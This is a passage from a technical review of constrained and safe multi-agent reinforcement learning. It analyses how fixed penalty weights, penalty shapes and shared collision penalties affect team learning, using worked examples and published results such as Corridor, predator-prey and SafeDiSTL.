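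The weighted version gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step in the middle and, for each step in an outer location, a reward equal to that location's weight. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the middle at every opportunity and spends half its time there, so it cannot spend a third of its time in each outer location. If one location's weight is above 1 and higher than the other's, the agent stays there permanently. If both weights are exactly 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the agent has no guidance. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by continuing to change the weights while the agent acts.

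### Teams without a shared coin

A single agent can randomise between two plans by tossing a coin and following the result. A team can do this only if all of its agents follow the same result, and agents that act separately may have no way to do so.

Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024) proved in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (listed by ICLR as *On the Hardness of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*) that this can leave a duality gap. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1 at every step, and the situation never changes. The team earns 1 whenever the choices match. It also has two safety scores, one counting the steps on which both choose 0 and the other counting the steps on which both choose 1. With a discount factor of γ = 1/2, the most the team can earn is 2, and each safety score must be at least 1/8.

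With a shared coin, the agents can always match, using 0 on some steps and 1 on others, and earn the full 2. If they randomise separately, let p and q be their probabilities of choosing 0. The reward is 2pq + 2(1 − p)(1 − q), and the constraints are 2pq ≥ 1/8 and 2(1 − p)(1 − q) ≥ 1/8. Their best choice is p = q = 1/4 or p = q = 3/4, which earns 5/4 because they mismatch on some steps. The best bound from any pair of weights is still 2, so the gap is 3/4.

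No pair of weights produces a team that meets both constraints. For any weights, the highest weighted reward comes from both agents always choosing 0 or both always choosing 1, and each policy leaves one safety score at zero. When Chen and colleagues ran a method that adjusts the weights during training, the team switched back and forth between these two policies and never met the constraints.

The gap exists because mixing two joint policies in which the agents act independently usually produces one in which they do not. If a team chooses 0-0 half the time and 1-1 the other half, its agents never mismatch, but if each agent independently chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, they mismatch on half of the steps. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that the gap persists when the agents' policies are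 parameterised, as they are with neural networks.

Chen and colleagues consider only policies that depend on the current state. In their example, a shared clock would close the gap. Both agents could choose 1 at the fourth step and 0 at every other step. The fourth step has a discounted weight of exactly 1/8, so both constraints hold and the team earns the full 2.

Memory does not always close the gap for agents that randomise separately, so the theorem to that effect in Khan and Subramanian (2023), *A Strong Duality Result for Constrained POMDPs with Multiple Cooperative Agents*, cannot hold as broadly as stated. A counterexample is the same example with γ changed to 0.1 and each safety score required to reach 0.2. The first step now has a weight of 1, and all later steps together have a weight of about 0.11. If the agents agree in advance on 0 or 1 for the first step, the other safety score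 cannot reach 0.2, so they have to randomise on that step and risk a mismatch. They can earn at most about 0.69, compared with 1.11 for a team with a shared coin.

A designer could close the gap by giving all agents the same random number at the start of each episode, so they can choose a plan together without communicating. The agents don't need this shared number when the budget is zero, because if a randomising team never has a collision, every plan it mixes is collision-free, and it can use the best of them every time.

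### The shape of the penalty

A penalty is exact if, at some finite weight, the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one. Whether it can be exact depends partly on how the penalty grows with the violation. Suppose two agents, each with a radius of 0.15, can save time by overlapping, and each unit of overlap depth h improves the task score by 2 points. The depth can't exceed 0.3, where the agents' centres coincide.

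| Shape | Charge | Best overlap depth |
|---|---|---|
| Step | β for any overlap | 0 if β is above 0.6 |
| Hinge | βh | 0 if β is above 2 |
| Quadratic | βh² | 1/β, once β is above about 3.3 |

The step and hinge penalties are exact here, but the quadratic penalty is not, because its slope is zero at the point of contact. A very small overlap adds almost no penalty but still saves time, so a weight of 10 leaves an overlap of 0.1 and a weight of 100 leaves 0.01.

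The particle tasks and the running robots both use step penalties, which stay the same however deeply two agents overlap. Once the agents touch, the penalty gives them no reason to keep the overlap shallow. A hinge penalty grows with depth, which may make it easier to learn from. The weight a hinge penalty needs depends on how much the agents gain per unit of depth, while the weight a step penalty needs depends on the most they can gain in total from an overlap.

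For a positive budget, a hinge can charge only for the part of the average penalty that exceeds the budget:

L(π) + β max(0, K(π) − d).

This removes the overcaution, because the team is not penalized until it exceeds its budget. On the curve for Teams A and B, with a budget of 2, every weight above 1.5 now gives the right answer. A hinge also solves problems that no weighted sum can. In the cosine example with ε = 0.5, any weight above about 1.73 gives π/6. In Chen and colleagues' original example, penalizing any shortfall in the two safety scores with a weight above 6 makes the best independent policies optimal, although a learning algorithm may still have difficulty finding them. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism.

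When the budget d is zero, the formula becomes L(π) + βK(π), because K is never negative. The ordinary weighted sum is then the same as a hinge on the excess over the budget, so it can be exact.

A benchmark cannot build the hinge for a positive budget into its reward, because K is an average over many episodes and the environment computes reward one episode at a time. The training algorithm has to estimate K and apply the charge when the estimate exceeds the budget. Charging each episode for its own excess would be a stricter rule. For example, a team with a penalty of 20 in one episode and none in the next nine exactly meets an average budget of 2, but the stricter rule would charge it for an excess of 18 in that one episode, or 1.8 per episode on average.

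In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) train single agents with a quadratic penalty on the estimated excess over budget. The penalty is zero whenever the policy is within budget, and the algorithm scales it down where small policy changes have a large effect on safety, to avoid overcorrecting. Because a quadratic penalty is not exact, it would normally leave the policy slightly over budget. They therefore combine it with a Lagrange multiplier, and prove that the same policies satisfy the standard first-order conditions for an optimum in the combined problem as in the original constrained problem.

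## What experiments show when the penalty weight is varied

With a budget of zero, every penalty weight above some threshold gives the right optimum in theory, but the choice of weight still affected the results in experiments by Zhang, So and colleagues (2025). In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, they trained teams with three different weights. The lightest led to frequent violations and the heaviest to poor task performance. They used these teams as a comparison for Def-MARL, the training method the paper introduces, which handles the constraint separately from the task cost.

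### Three weights and a narrow corridor

At each step, the penalised teams tried to minimise

l + β max(h, 0),

where l is the task cost and h is positive whenever an agent is breaking a constraint. Zhang and colleagues set β to 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5. They used six particle tasks with three agents each, and two running tasks from Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo. They trained each method with three random seeds and tested the trained teams from 32 starting conditions. For each method they plotted the task cost of an episode against the share of agents that stayed safe throughout it.

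The plots have no numbers for the individual weights, but the overall pattern is clear. With a penalty weight of 0.02, teams generally had low task costs and often broke the constraints. At 0.5, they were much safer but had high task costs. Def-MARL teams were about as safe as the teams trained at 0.5 and had much lower task costs. Results for a given weight also varied a great deal from task to task, whereas Def-MARL used the same settings throughout.

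In the Corridor task, three agents have to cover three goals on the other side of a gap too narrow for two agents side by side, so they must take turns passing through. Zhang and colleagues' pictures of the final positions show that the Def-MARL team covered all three goals, the team trained with a penalty weight of 0.02 left one agent behind, and the team trained with a weight of 0.5 ignored the goals altogether. The pictures don't show how often each outcome occurred across all seeds and starting positions.

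Another comparison method produced the same two failures. It was supposed to adjust its penalty weight during training, but the standard code uses a learning rate of only 10⁻⁷, so the weight stays close to its initial value and in practice acts as a fixed penalty. With an initial weight of 1, the team left an agent behind, and with 5 it stopped pursuing the goals. The two methods' weights are evidently on different scales, since a weight of 1 here had the same effect as 0.02 in the other method.

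### The price of an unsafe step

According to the appendix, h equals the depth of the overlap plus 0.5 when two agents overlap. The agents have a radius of 0.05, so they can overlap by at most 0.1, and h lies between 0.5 and 0.6, which makes it very nearly a step penalty. An unsafe step therefore adds at least half the weight β to the combined cost, or at least 0.01 at β = 0.02 and 0.25 at β = 0.5. Because h is the largest violation anywhere in the team, two simultaneous collisions add no more than the worse one would alone.

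The task cost is small by comparison. It is an average over the three goals, where each goal contributes 0.01 times the distance to the nearest agent, another 0.001 if that agent is not on the goal, and a tiny term for acceleration. If one goal stays uncovered at a distance of 1 for all 128 steps of an episode, the distance term adds about 0.43 to the total, or 0.47 with the 0.001 term included.

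A distance of 1 is an extreme case, since the arena is only one unit across. If two agents have crossed the corridor and settled on their goals, one of them may be 0.3 units from the third goal. Leaving that goal uncovered for a whole episode then adds a cost of only 0.17. The table shows how many unsafe steps would raise the combined cost as much as leaving goals uncovered for an entire episode.

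| Weight β | Minimum penalty per unsafe step | One goal uncovered, nearest agent 0.3 away | One goal uncovered, nearest agent 1 away | All three goals uncovered, nearest agents 1 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 17 steps | 47 steps | 141 steps |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 3.4 steps | 9.4 steps | 28 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 steps | 1.9 steps | 5.6 steps |

At a penalty weight of 0.02, ignoring all three goals reduces the reward as much as 141 unsafe steps would, which is more steps than an episode contains. At 0.5, the reduction equals that of fewer than six unsafe steps. Training discounts later steps, which changes these figures somewhat, but not nearly enough to close the 25-fold gap between them.

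### Did the penalty move the optimum?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the penalty changed which policy was best. They say the lightly penalised team left an agent behind to reduce its safety penalty, and the heavier penalty shifted the optimum so far that only safety mattered.

This is hard to reconcile with the zero-budget result. A violation-free policy incurs no penalty at any weight, so the policy that maximises the penalised objective must do the task at least as well as the best violation-free policy. If a team can cross the corridor without violations and cover the goals, a team that ignores the goals has not found the best policy for its training objective.

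Def-MARL's results suggest that a nearly safe crossing was possible. In Corridor, 97.9% of its agents stayed safe, with an average task cost of 0.247. If the unsafe agents were all in different episodes, 6.3% of episodes had a violation. If each violation also lasted ten steps, this would add about 0.16 at β = 0.5 and the minimum penalty, for a combined cost of 0.40. A team that stayed half a unit from every goal would have a cost of 0.77, so the Def-MARL team would do better even on the objective that the heavily penalised team was trained to minimise.

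The published task costs need some caution, because the paper reports negative totals in tests with 32 or more agents, and its cost formula cannot produce negative values. The totals may include an unexplained offset. An offset common to all methods would not affect the comparison in the plots, where Def-MARL was about as safe as the teams trained with a penalty weight of 0.5 and had much lower task costs.

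More likely, the heavily penalised team never learned to cross. Suppose all three goals are one unit away, so that a team that stays put has a task loss of 1.41 per episode, and a half-trained team has cut this to 0.70. At β = 0.02, the half-trained team can take 70 unsafe steps before it scores worse than a team that never moves. At 0.1 it can take 14, and at 0.5 only two. An agent in the corridor has less than 0.05 units of clearance on each side, and its actions are partly random during training, so early attempts to cross will often exceed that limit. The penalty can also outweigh the task signal. One unsafe step at β = 0.5 adds about 23 times the task loss of a step on which every goal is a full unit away.

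A penalty weight that is too low does not explain why a team leaves one agent behind, because the optimal team should then cross recklessly rather than fail to cross. A different explanation is the task cost, which measures the distance from each goal to its nearest agent. Once two agents are through the corridor, the third can move a long way toward the last goal without reducing the cost, because a teammate is still closer to it. The third agent therefore gets little learning signal until it has nearly arrived, while any collision on the way is penalised immediately.

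The same paper's drone experiments support this reading. A central planner that knew the drones' physics minimised the same task cost as Def-MARL, and this cost contains no collision penalty. The planner failed in all 16 runs because only the drone closest to the goals tried to reach them. When the researchers assigned each drone its own goal, the planner succeeded in 87.5% of runs. The task cost alone can therefore leave agents stranded.

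Still, Def-MARL was trained on that task cost too, and all its agents crossed. The penalty probably mattered by changing which of several stable behaviors training reached. This is consistent with a caption in the paper, which describes the altered cost function as only "(partly)" responsible. A direct test would be to take a team that already crosses safely and continue training it at β = 0.5. If the team kept crossing, the original failure was one of learning, but if it gradually stopped reaching the goals, the case for a shifted optimum would be stronger.

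Results on another task, in which three agents spread out along a line, allow a rough estimate of how heavy the penalty weight should have been. Widening Def-MARL's safety margin from 0.4 to 0.5 raised the share of safe agents from 98.6% to 100% and the task cost from 0.117 to 0.127. If each violation lasted five steps, the two margins would score equally at a penalty weight between 0.1 and 0.2. A weight of 0.02 would then be too light to deter violations, and 0.5 would be heavy enough in principle. The estimate is fragile, since the task cost varied between runs by far more than 0.010. But it suggests that weights heavy enough to deter violations may also stop untrained agents from learning the task.

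### Changing the shape of the penalty in a power grid

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) varied the shape of the penalty instead of its weight in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*. (They are not the Wang and colleagues of the 2026 paper.) Rooftop solar panels can push the voltage in a local grid out of its permitted range. In the paper's benchmark, each agent controls the inverter of one solar installation, and the team has to keep the voltage everywhere within 5% of its reference value. The agents do this by generating or absorbing reactive power, which shifts the voltage but does no useful work, so they should also use as little of it as possible.

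The shared reward at each step is

r = −(average voltage penalty) − 0.1 × (average reactive power).

The weight here multiplies the task side, so a smaller weight would make safety count for more. Wang, Xu and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 and compared three voltage penalties. One grows in proportion to the deviation from the reference voltage, and another with the square of that deviation. They designed the third, which they call the bowl, to be almost flat inside the permitted range and steep outside it.

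*Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a thesis that uses the same penalties, gives the settings for the bowl penalty. With these settings, the penalty is close to zero at the reference voltage, about 0.005 at the edge of the permitted range (a deviation of 0.05), and 0.105 at a deviation of 0.10. It rises more than ten times as steeply just outside the range as just inside it.

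Wang, Xu and colleagues trained seven algorithms with each penalty on three networks. They measured the power lost and the share of time steps on which the whole network was within the permitted range. The median results across the algorithms follow.

| Network | Proportional penalty | Squared penalty | Bowl penalty | Their choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agents | best voltage control | worst overall | good control, low losses | proportional |
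| 22 agents | best voltage control, highest losses | worst overall | good control, low losses | bowl |
| 38 agents | behind squared on both measures | best control, lowest losses | behind squared on both measures | squared |

All three penalties apply even to safe deviations, so none is an activated safety penalty in the sense used so far. The guarantee for a zero budget therefore doesn't apply, because it requires that safe policies incur no penalty. With the proportional penalty, a team at 3% above the reference voltage gains as much from each further correction as a team at 6%, although only the team at 6% is breaking a rule. The team at 3% may then use reactive power on unnecessary corrections. Wang, Xu and colleagues expected this waste from a penalty of this shape, and it is a plausible reason for the high losses on the 22-agent network. This penalty can therefore move the optimum away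 from the best safe policy.

The reversal on the largest network is harder to interpret. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that gentler slopes make it easier for many agents to adapt to one another. But the networks differ in layout, voltage levels and, in one case, the amount of solar power and the range of actions, so the number of agents may not be the cause. Changing the penalty's shape also changes its effective weight. Squaring a deviation of 0.05 gives 0.0025, a twentieth of the original value, while the penalty for reactive power stays the same. Without rescaling, a comparison of the proportional and squared penalties therefore partly measures the effect of a lighter weight.

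This could be seen only with the benchmark's separate measures, because each shape defines a different reward, so the three sets of training scores are not on a common scale.

### The same pattern with single robots

Single agents are also sensitive to the penalty weight. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested fixed weights of 1, 5 and 50 on simulated robots. In one task, a four-legged robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a zone narrower than the circle. At a weight of 1, it ran for reward and built up very high safety costs. At 5, it stayed safe but never learned to earn any reward. This is an early result with an older learning algorithm, but the two failures are much the same as in Corridor, and they occurred at weights that differed by a factor of five.

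Newer results are more mixed. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared safe learning methods on eight single-robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten seeds each and a budget of 25 units of safety cost per episode. One baseline subtracts the safety cost from the reward at a weight of 1. *CRAX* did not vary this weight, but its results show how much the weight's effect depends on the task. This baseline met the budget in seven of the eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest.

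The method's average safety cost ranged from 1.0 to 150.8 even within the easiest level. The table compares it with a method that adjusts the weight during training.

| Task | Fixed weight: reward | Fixed weight: safety cost | Adjusted weight: reward | Adjusted weight: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid under a speed limit, easiest level | 2,220.5 | 1.0 | 2,442.8 | 12.0 |
| Pushing a block past hazards, easiest level | 26.9 | 150.8 | 26.6 | 17.6 |
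| Two-legged walker on a path with hazards, hardest level | 4,302.8 | 8.9 | 2,076.2 | 14.8 |

In the humanoid task, the fixed weight was too heavy and left almost all of the budget unused, as theory predicts when the budget is positive. Tomilin and colleagues describe the baseline as settling into a compromise between reward and safety, which fits this case well.

It does not fit the block-pushing task, where the fixed weight brought practically the same reward as the adjusted one but more than eight times the safety cost. Another method in the comparison, FOCOPS, earned a reward of 64.3 with a safety cost of 24.4. Because it did better on both measures, it would have a higher combined score at any weight. The penalised robot's problem was failing to optimise its own objective, more than settling on a poor compromise. The general learning settings may be part of the cause. For three of the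 other methods, limiting how much the policy could change in one update raised the reward on this task from between 25 and 34 to more than 80, but Tomilin and colleagues did not try this with the fixed penalty.

The walker result favors penalties. On the task's hardest level, training with the fixed weight produced roughly twice as much reward as any other method that met the budget, and it stayed well within that budget.

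### What makes a penalty work

The strongest results for penalties in these experiments come from changing what the penalty measures. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) trained a small wheeled robot to reach targets without a map, using 11 distance readings and the target's relative position. It replaced the ordinary collision cost, which signals only that the robot has hit something, with an estimate of how often the robot's policy would choose a dangerous action in similar situations.

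The estimate starts from simple handwritten rules, such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". When the robot enters a situation that a rule covers, the algorithm samples many similar situations, with the obstacle still close in front but the target in different places. It runs the policy on each and counts how often the policy chooses the forbidden action. If that happens in 30 of 100 samples, the penalty is 0.3. Whenever the robot does something unsafe, the algorithm also creates a new rule that covers the unsafe action and a small region around the situation in which it occurred.

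Sampling can estimate the share of dangerous choices quickly. A formal verification tool took about two and a half minutes to calculate the exact share, while an estimate from 100 samples took about 0.05 seconds and differed from the exact value by 0.69% on average.

The researchers then tested the trained robots in a larger environment that they had not seen before, with both fixed and moving obstacles.

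| Training method | Targets reached | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| No safety signal | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Ordinary collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| Penalty for dangerous choices | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Weight adjusted during training | 2.5 | 18.2 |

The new penalty beat the ordinary one on both safety cost and targets reached. It also kept the safety cost about as low as the method with an adjustable weight did, while reaching three times as many targets. To make the comparison fair, Marchesini and colleagues set that method's cost budget to the average cost of the ordinary penalty.

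The penalty's main advantage seems to be that it carries more information. It is graded, so a policy that makes fewer dangerous choices is penalized less even before it stops making them. It also draws on many imagined situations for every real one, so the robot does not need to crash in each of them to learn. In Corridor, by contrast, the penalty was zero until contact and then jumped almost to its maximum, which gave the agents very little information about how to get through the gap.

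Knowledge of the task also helped but was not essential. Rules that covered every possible target position worked better than rules limited to a small region of fixed size, but even the limited rules outperformed the ordinary penalty. In a separate task with a simulated drone, the researchers used only rules that the algorithm created from unsafe moves. The graded penalty again gave the best balance between reward and safety.

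Even with this method, the robot was not strictly safe. Its safety cost was 17.9, well above zero, and it reached fewer targets than a robot trained without a safety signal. The improvement was also uneven. For policies trained among fixed obstacles, the researchers used the verification tool and added up the shares of dangerous choices under the three main rules. The total was 1.11 with the new penalty and 1.21 with the ordinary one, a small difference given how much the individual figures varied between runs.

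All of these tests involved a single robot, for which the rule against driving into a nearby obstacle is nearly always sound. When the obstacle is a teammate, moving forward may be safe if the teammate is about to clear the way, and staying still may be dangerous if it is not. A rule based only on one agent's view and action cannot distinguish these cases.

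## How a shared penalty misleads individual agents

A shared penalty lowers every agent's reward, even if some agents acted well. Working out how much each agent contributed to a joint result is called credit assignment. It is also difficult with task rewards, but a safety penalty is often large and sudden, and one or two agents may have caused it.

### Charging the bystanders

Many learning algorithms make an action more likely if the return that followed was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse. A shared collision penalty therefore makes every agent less likely to repeat what it was doing at the time of the collision. If a bystander's actions have no effect on collisions, these changes cancel out in the long run, because collisions follow all of its actions equally often. The penalty still adds noise to the bystander's learning signal, even though the signal is correct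 on average.

The noise can be large. Suppose that early in training a collision carries a penalty of 10 and happens on 10% of steps, whatever the bystander does. The bystander goes left on 50 steps and right on 50. The expected penalty is 1 per step either way, but with so few steps the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.6. That is as much as the whole team lost per step for being away from its targets in the earlier example, where three agents each stayed 0.2 units away. The bystander may well learn to avoid going left for no reason. With a hundred times as many steps, the standard deviation falls to 0.06.

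More data helps less when the teammates are learning too. If a teammate becomes more careful just as the bystander starts to go right more often, going right will appear to have prevented the collisions.

Penalizing only the agents that collide, as the Farama Foundation's code does for half of each agent's reward, would spare uninvolved agents but could still penalize agents that did not cause the collision. Teng, Li and Huang (2026) make this point in *CARGO* about cars merging onto a motorway, where the vehicle exposed to a collision risk may not be its source. A car that brakes sharply may cause a crash between two cars behind it.

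### The penalty game

A shared penalty can also mislead an agent on average, however much data it has. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) shows this with a small game. Two agents, A and B, each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the reward shown in the table. The penalty k is zero or negative.

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
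|---|---|---|---|
| A plays 1 | 10 | 0 | k |
| A plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| A plays 3 | k | 0 | 10 |

The agents get the best result, 10, when both play action 1 or both play action 3. This is true for every value of the penalty k, because a coordinated team never incurs it. Action 2 is safe because it never leads to the penalty, but it yields at most 2.

Early in training, B explores by choosing at random. Against a random partner, A's average rewards are

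action 1 or 3: (10 + 0 + k)/3

action 2: (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2/3.

The safe action looks better when 10 + k < 2, or k < −8. At k = −100, the good actions average −30. B faces the same payoffs, so both agents drift toward action 2. Once both always play it, neither can gain by changing alone, because actions 1 and 3 would earn 0 while action 2 earns 2.

A larger penalty also means that one agent has to commit more firmly before the other has any reason to join it. Suppose B plays action 1 with probability p and splits the rest equally between the other two. Action 1 is then better for A than action 2 when

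10p + k(1 − p)/2 > 1 − p.

At k = −8 this requires p above 33%, at k = −20 above 52%, and at k = −100 above 84%.

Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials for each penalty and found that the agents earned the reward of 10 less often as the penalty grew. These agents could observe each other's actions and learned a separate value for every pair of actions, including the two pairs worth 10. This helped little because they still chose each action by averaging its values over what they expected their partner to do. Agents that ignored each other's actions showed the same general pattern.

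Researchers call this problem relative overgeneralisation. An agent judges an action by its average result given how its teammates currently behave, so it rejects an action that would be excellent if they cooperated. This is another reason a heavily penalised team may freeze even though the penalty has not changed which joint policy is best.

One remedy is optimism, which gives more weight to an action's good results than to its bad ones. The simplest version in Claus and Boutilier values each action as if the partner will make the best matching choice. It did badly at k = −10 because there were two good pairs and the agents could not tell which one to aim for. Two versions that also considered the partner's likely behavior reached 10 every time. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) review later methods of this kind and show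 that optimism amounts to seeking risk. Much safety work instead trains agents to avoid risk.

Optimism is an awkward remedy when the penalty represents real harm. An optimistic agent discounts bad results because a teammate's exploration may have caused them. If it discounts collisions in the same way, it will also discount the ones it caused.

### Hunting with a punishment for lone attempts

Larger experiments use a hunting task called predator-prey. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) uses a version in which eight agents hunt eight prey on a 10 × 10 grid. The team earns 10 if two agents next to the same prey both choose the catch action, but receives a punishment p if only one does.

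Counting only the immediate reward, an attempt breaks even when the chance that a teammate joins in is |p|/(10 + |p|). That is 9% for a punishment of −1, 13% for −1.5 and 17% for −2. A teammate that is beside the prey and acting at random has about five moves available, so it joins in about 20% of the time. At −2, an attempt is therefore worthwhile only if a teammate is beside the prey at least five times out of six, which is unlikely when all the agents are wandering at random.

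Böhmer and colleagues compared several learning methods. The simplest, VDN, learns a separate score for each agent's actions and adds the scores to estimate the team's return. With no punishment, VDN did as well as the researchers' own method. It became unreliable as the punishment grew and failed completely at −1.5. At −2, VDN and two other common methods, QMIX and independent learning, ended with a return of zero, which means the teams had stopped hunting. The researchers' own method, which also learns a score for each pair of agents' actions, still came close to the best possible return at −2, so the good joint policy could still be found.

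Part of the problem is that the methods cannot represent some reward structures. QMIX combines the agents' separate scores more flexibly than VDN, but its estimate for the team can never fall when one agent's score rises. *Weighted QMIX* (2020) gives the example of a game in which the reward is 8 if both agents choose the first of three actions, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. QMIX's closest fit assigns −12 to every pair that includes the first action, even the pair whose true reward is 8. More exploration would not help, because this is the best fit when the method has seen every pair equally often.

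Weighted QMIX counts errors more heavily for joint actions that it may be undervaluing. Both versions solved the hunting task with a penalty of −2. Lowe and colleagues' method failed, even though its critics receive every agent's actions during training, so information about teammates was not enough by itself.

Weighted QMIX also failed on harder hunts. *CURO* (2022) kept the punishment at −2 but required three agents for each capture, and Weighted QMIX learned nothing useful. *UneVEn* (2020) also required three agents, but gave a reward of 1 for a capture and a penalty of between 0.004 and 0.016 for a failed attempt. VDN and Weighted QMIX worked with a penalty of 0.004 but failed at 0.008, where the reward for one capture still offsets the penalties for 125 failed attempts. A penalty far smaller than the task reward can therefore stop a team from learning if failed attempts greatly outnumber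 successes.

The paper then took the teams that had succeeded at a penalty of 0.004 and tested them at 0.2 and 0.5 without further training. All but those trained with the paper's own method did badly, because they had never learned to avoid failed attempts. At 0.004, such attempts had hardly affected their training scores.

Teams that fail often settle into a pattern of avoidance. In the hunting task of *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), all the agents on a failing team typically crowd into a corner of the grid.

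### From failed hunts to collisions

The hunting punishment penalises an agent for attempting the right action without help. The designers chose it to make coordination hard, not as a safety constraint. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applied the same idea to cooperative navigation, with a penalty when only one agent is close to the target. A collision penalty does nearly the opposite, since it applies when two agents are in the same place.

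What carries over is the averaging. In an invented example, two robots face each other across a gap that fits only one. If one goes and the other waits, the team earns 1. If both wait it earns 0, and if both go they collide and the team loses k. When the partner goes with probability q,

going earns (1 − q) − qk

waiting earns q.

Going is better than waiting only if q < 1/(2 + k), where q is the probability that the partner goes and k is the penalty. For a penalty of 10, the partner must go less than 8.3% of the time, and for a penalty of 50, less than 1.9%. If two robots each go at random 2% of the time, a penalty of 50 makes both better off waiting, even though the best joint plan earns 1 and never causes a collision.

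The trap is weaker here than in the penalty game. If its partner reliably waits, a robot gains by going, so two waiting robots should start to move once exploration has nearly stopped, though this may come too late in practice. Claus and Boutilier observed that when exploration fades gradually, agents take a long time to leave an established pattern, because they average over their experience and need a lot of new experience to outweigh the old. The same averaging may have contributed to the failure in Corridor, where the heavily penalised team ignored its goals.

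Penalizing damage in a computer game is closer to penalizing unsafe behavior. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a widely used set of combat tasks, by default rewards a team for harming the enemy and does not penalize it for its own losses. *UneVEn* added a penalty for damage to the team's own units. When this damage had half the weight of damage to the enemy, VDN and QMIX still solved nearly all the maps. When the weights were equal, they and several newer methods failed on many maps, including one that the benchmark classes as easy.

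The equal weighting may have changed which policy was best, because winning a battle usually involves some losses. But it cannot explain the whole failure. Under the same reward, the paper's own method outperformed the others on every map tested, so the others had not found the best policy.

### Dividing a violation among the agents

Another approach is to keep the team's safety penalty but divide it unequally. *SafeDiSTL* motivates this with an example of three warehouse robots pushing a large payload toward a delivery point. To steer around an obstacle, one robot should push sideways while the other two keep pushing forward. If the payload hits the obstacle and all three robots receive the same penalty, all three change their behavior, including the two that were right to push forward. Their corrections conflict, and the payload stops moving.

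The method first measures how badly the team broke the constraint in an episode. A function g(s) gives the safety margin in state s, such as the distance between payload and obstacle minus the required clearance. With several constraints, g(s) is the smallest margin. A negative margin is a violation, and its depth is max(0, −g(s)). The measure for the episode is the greatest depth reached.

To learn from this cost, the algorithm needs to know when it arose. It therefore keeps a running maximum and charges only for increases:

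Δcₜ = max(0, depthₜ − greatest depth before t).

If the depth over five steps is 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.06, the penalties are 0, 0.02, 0.03, 0 and 0.01. They add up to 0.06, the greatest depth. Penalizing the full depth at every step would give a total of 0.16. The running maximum doesn't depend on duration, so a payload that has already hit an obstacle can keep scraping along it without further penalty, as long as it goes no deeper than it already has.

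The next stage is to divide each charge among the agents. The simulator's equations of motion are differentiable, which means the algorithm can calculate how much a small change in any action would have changed the worst margin of the whole episode. The exact worst margin usually depends on a single moment, so the algorithm uses a smooth approximation that also takes account of other near-worst moments. The size of the resulting gradient is the agent's sensitivity zᵢ,ₜ. With N agents, agent i's share and charge at step t are

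wᵢ,ₜ = zᵢ,ₜ / Σⱼ zⱼ,ₜ

c̃ᵢ,ₜ = N × Δcₜ × wᵢ,ₜ.

Suppose three agents have sensitivities of 6, 3 and 1 when the maximum rises by 0.03. Their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their attributed costs are 0.054, 0.027 and 0.009. The mean of these costs is 0.03, the same as the original increase. Because the shares always add up to 1, the mean attributed cost equals the team's original cost at every step, and therefore over the whole episode. The algorithm also adjusts its penalty weight from the original cost, so dividing the cost differently among the agents cannot make an unsafe team appear to meet its budget.

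Dividing a penalty unequally among agents changes the learning signal even when the total stays the same. An equal penalty is noisy, but for a fixed set of policies it points in the right direction on average. *SafeDiSTL* acknowledges that its divided penalty has no such guarantee. Timing can introduce error because the algorithm divides each penalty according to the agents' influence at the step when the violation worsens, but the decisive mistake may have come 20 steps earlier, from an agent that now has little influence. The method relies on its learned cost estimates to carry the signal back to that decision.

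### Results in transport, navigation and traffic

The experiments cover three tasks, with six training seeds for each method. In transport, three agents push a package 50 times the weight of a single agent past one, two or three obstacles. In navigation, four agents pass through two barriers while staying close enough together to keep a communication network connected. In traffic, six agents control how many vehicles enter a city centre from the surrounding districts, and the centre must hold no more than about 8,786 vehicles.

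The comparison methods are MAPPO, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. MAPPO is a standard training method that here uses only the task reward, and the other two are Gu and colleagues' constrained methods. For transport and navigation, the table shows the safe success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the team finishes the task without breaking the constraint. For traffic, it shows completed trips as a percentage of MAPPO's.

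| Task | MAPPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, one obstacle | 8.8% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 35.6% |
| Transport, two obstacles | 2.5% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| Transport, three obstacles | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Navigation | 0.8% | 4.4% | 32.8% | 43.9% |
| Traffic (trips) | 100% | 47.6% | 42.5% | 71.4% |

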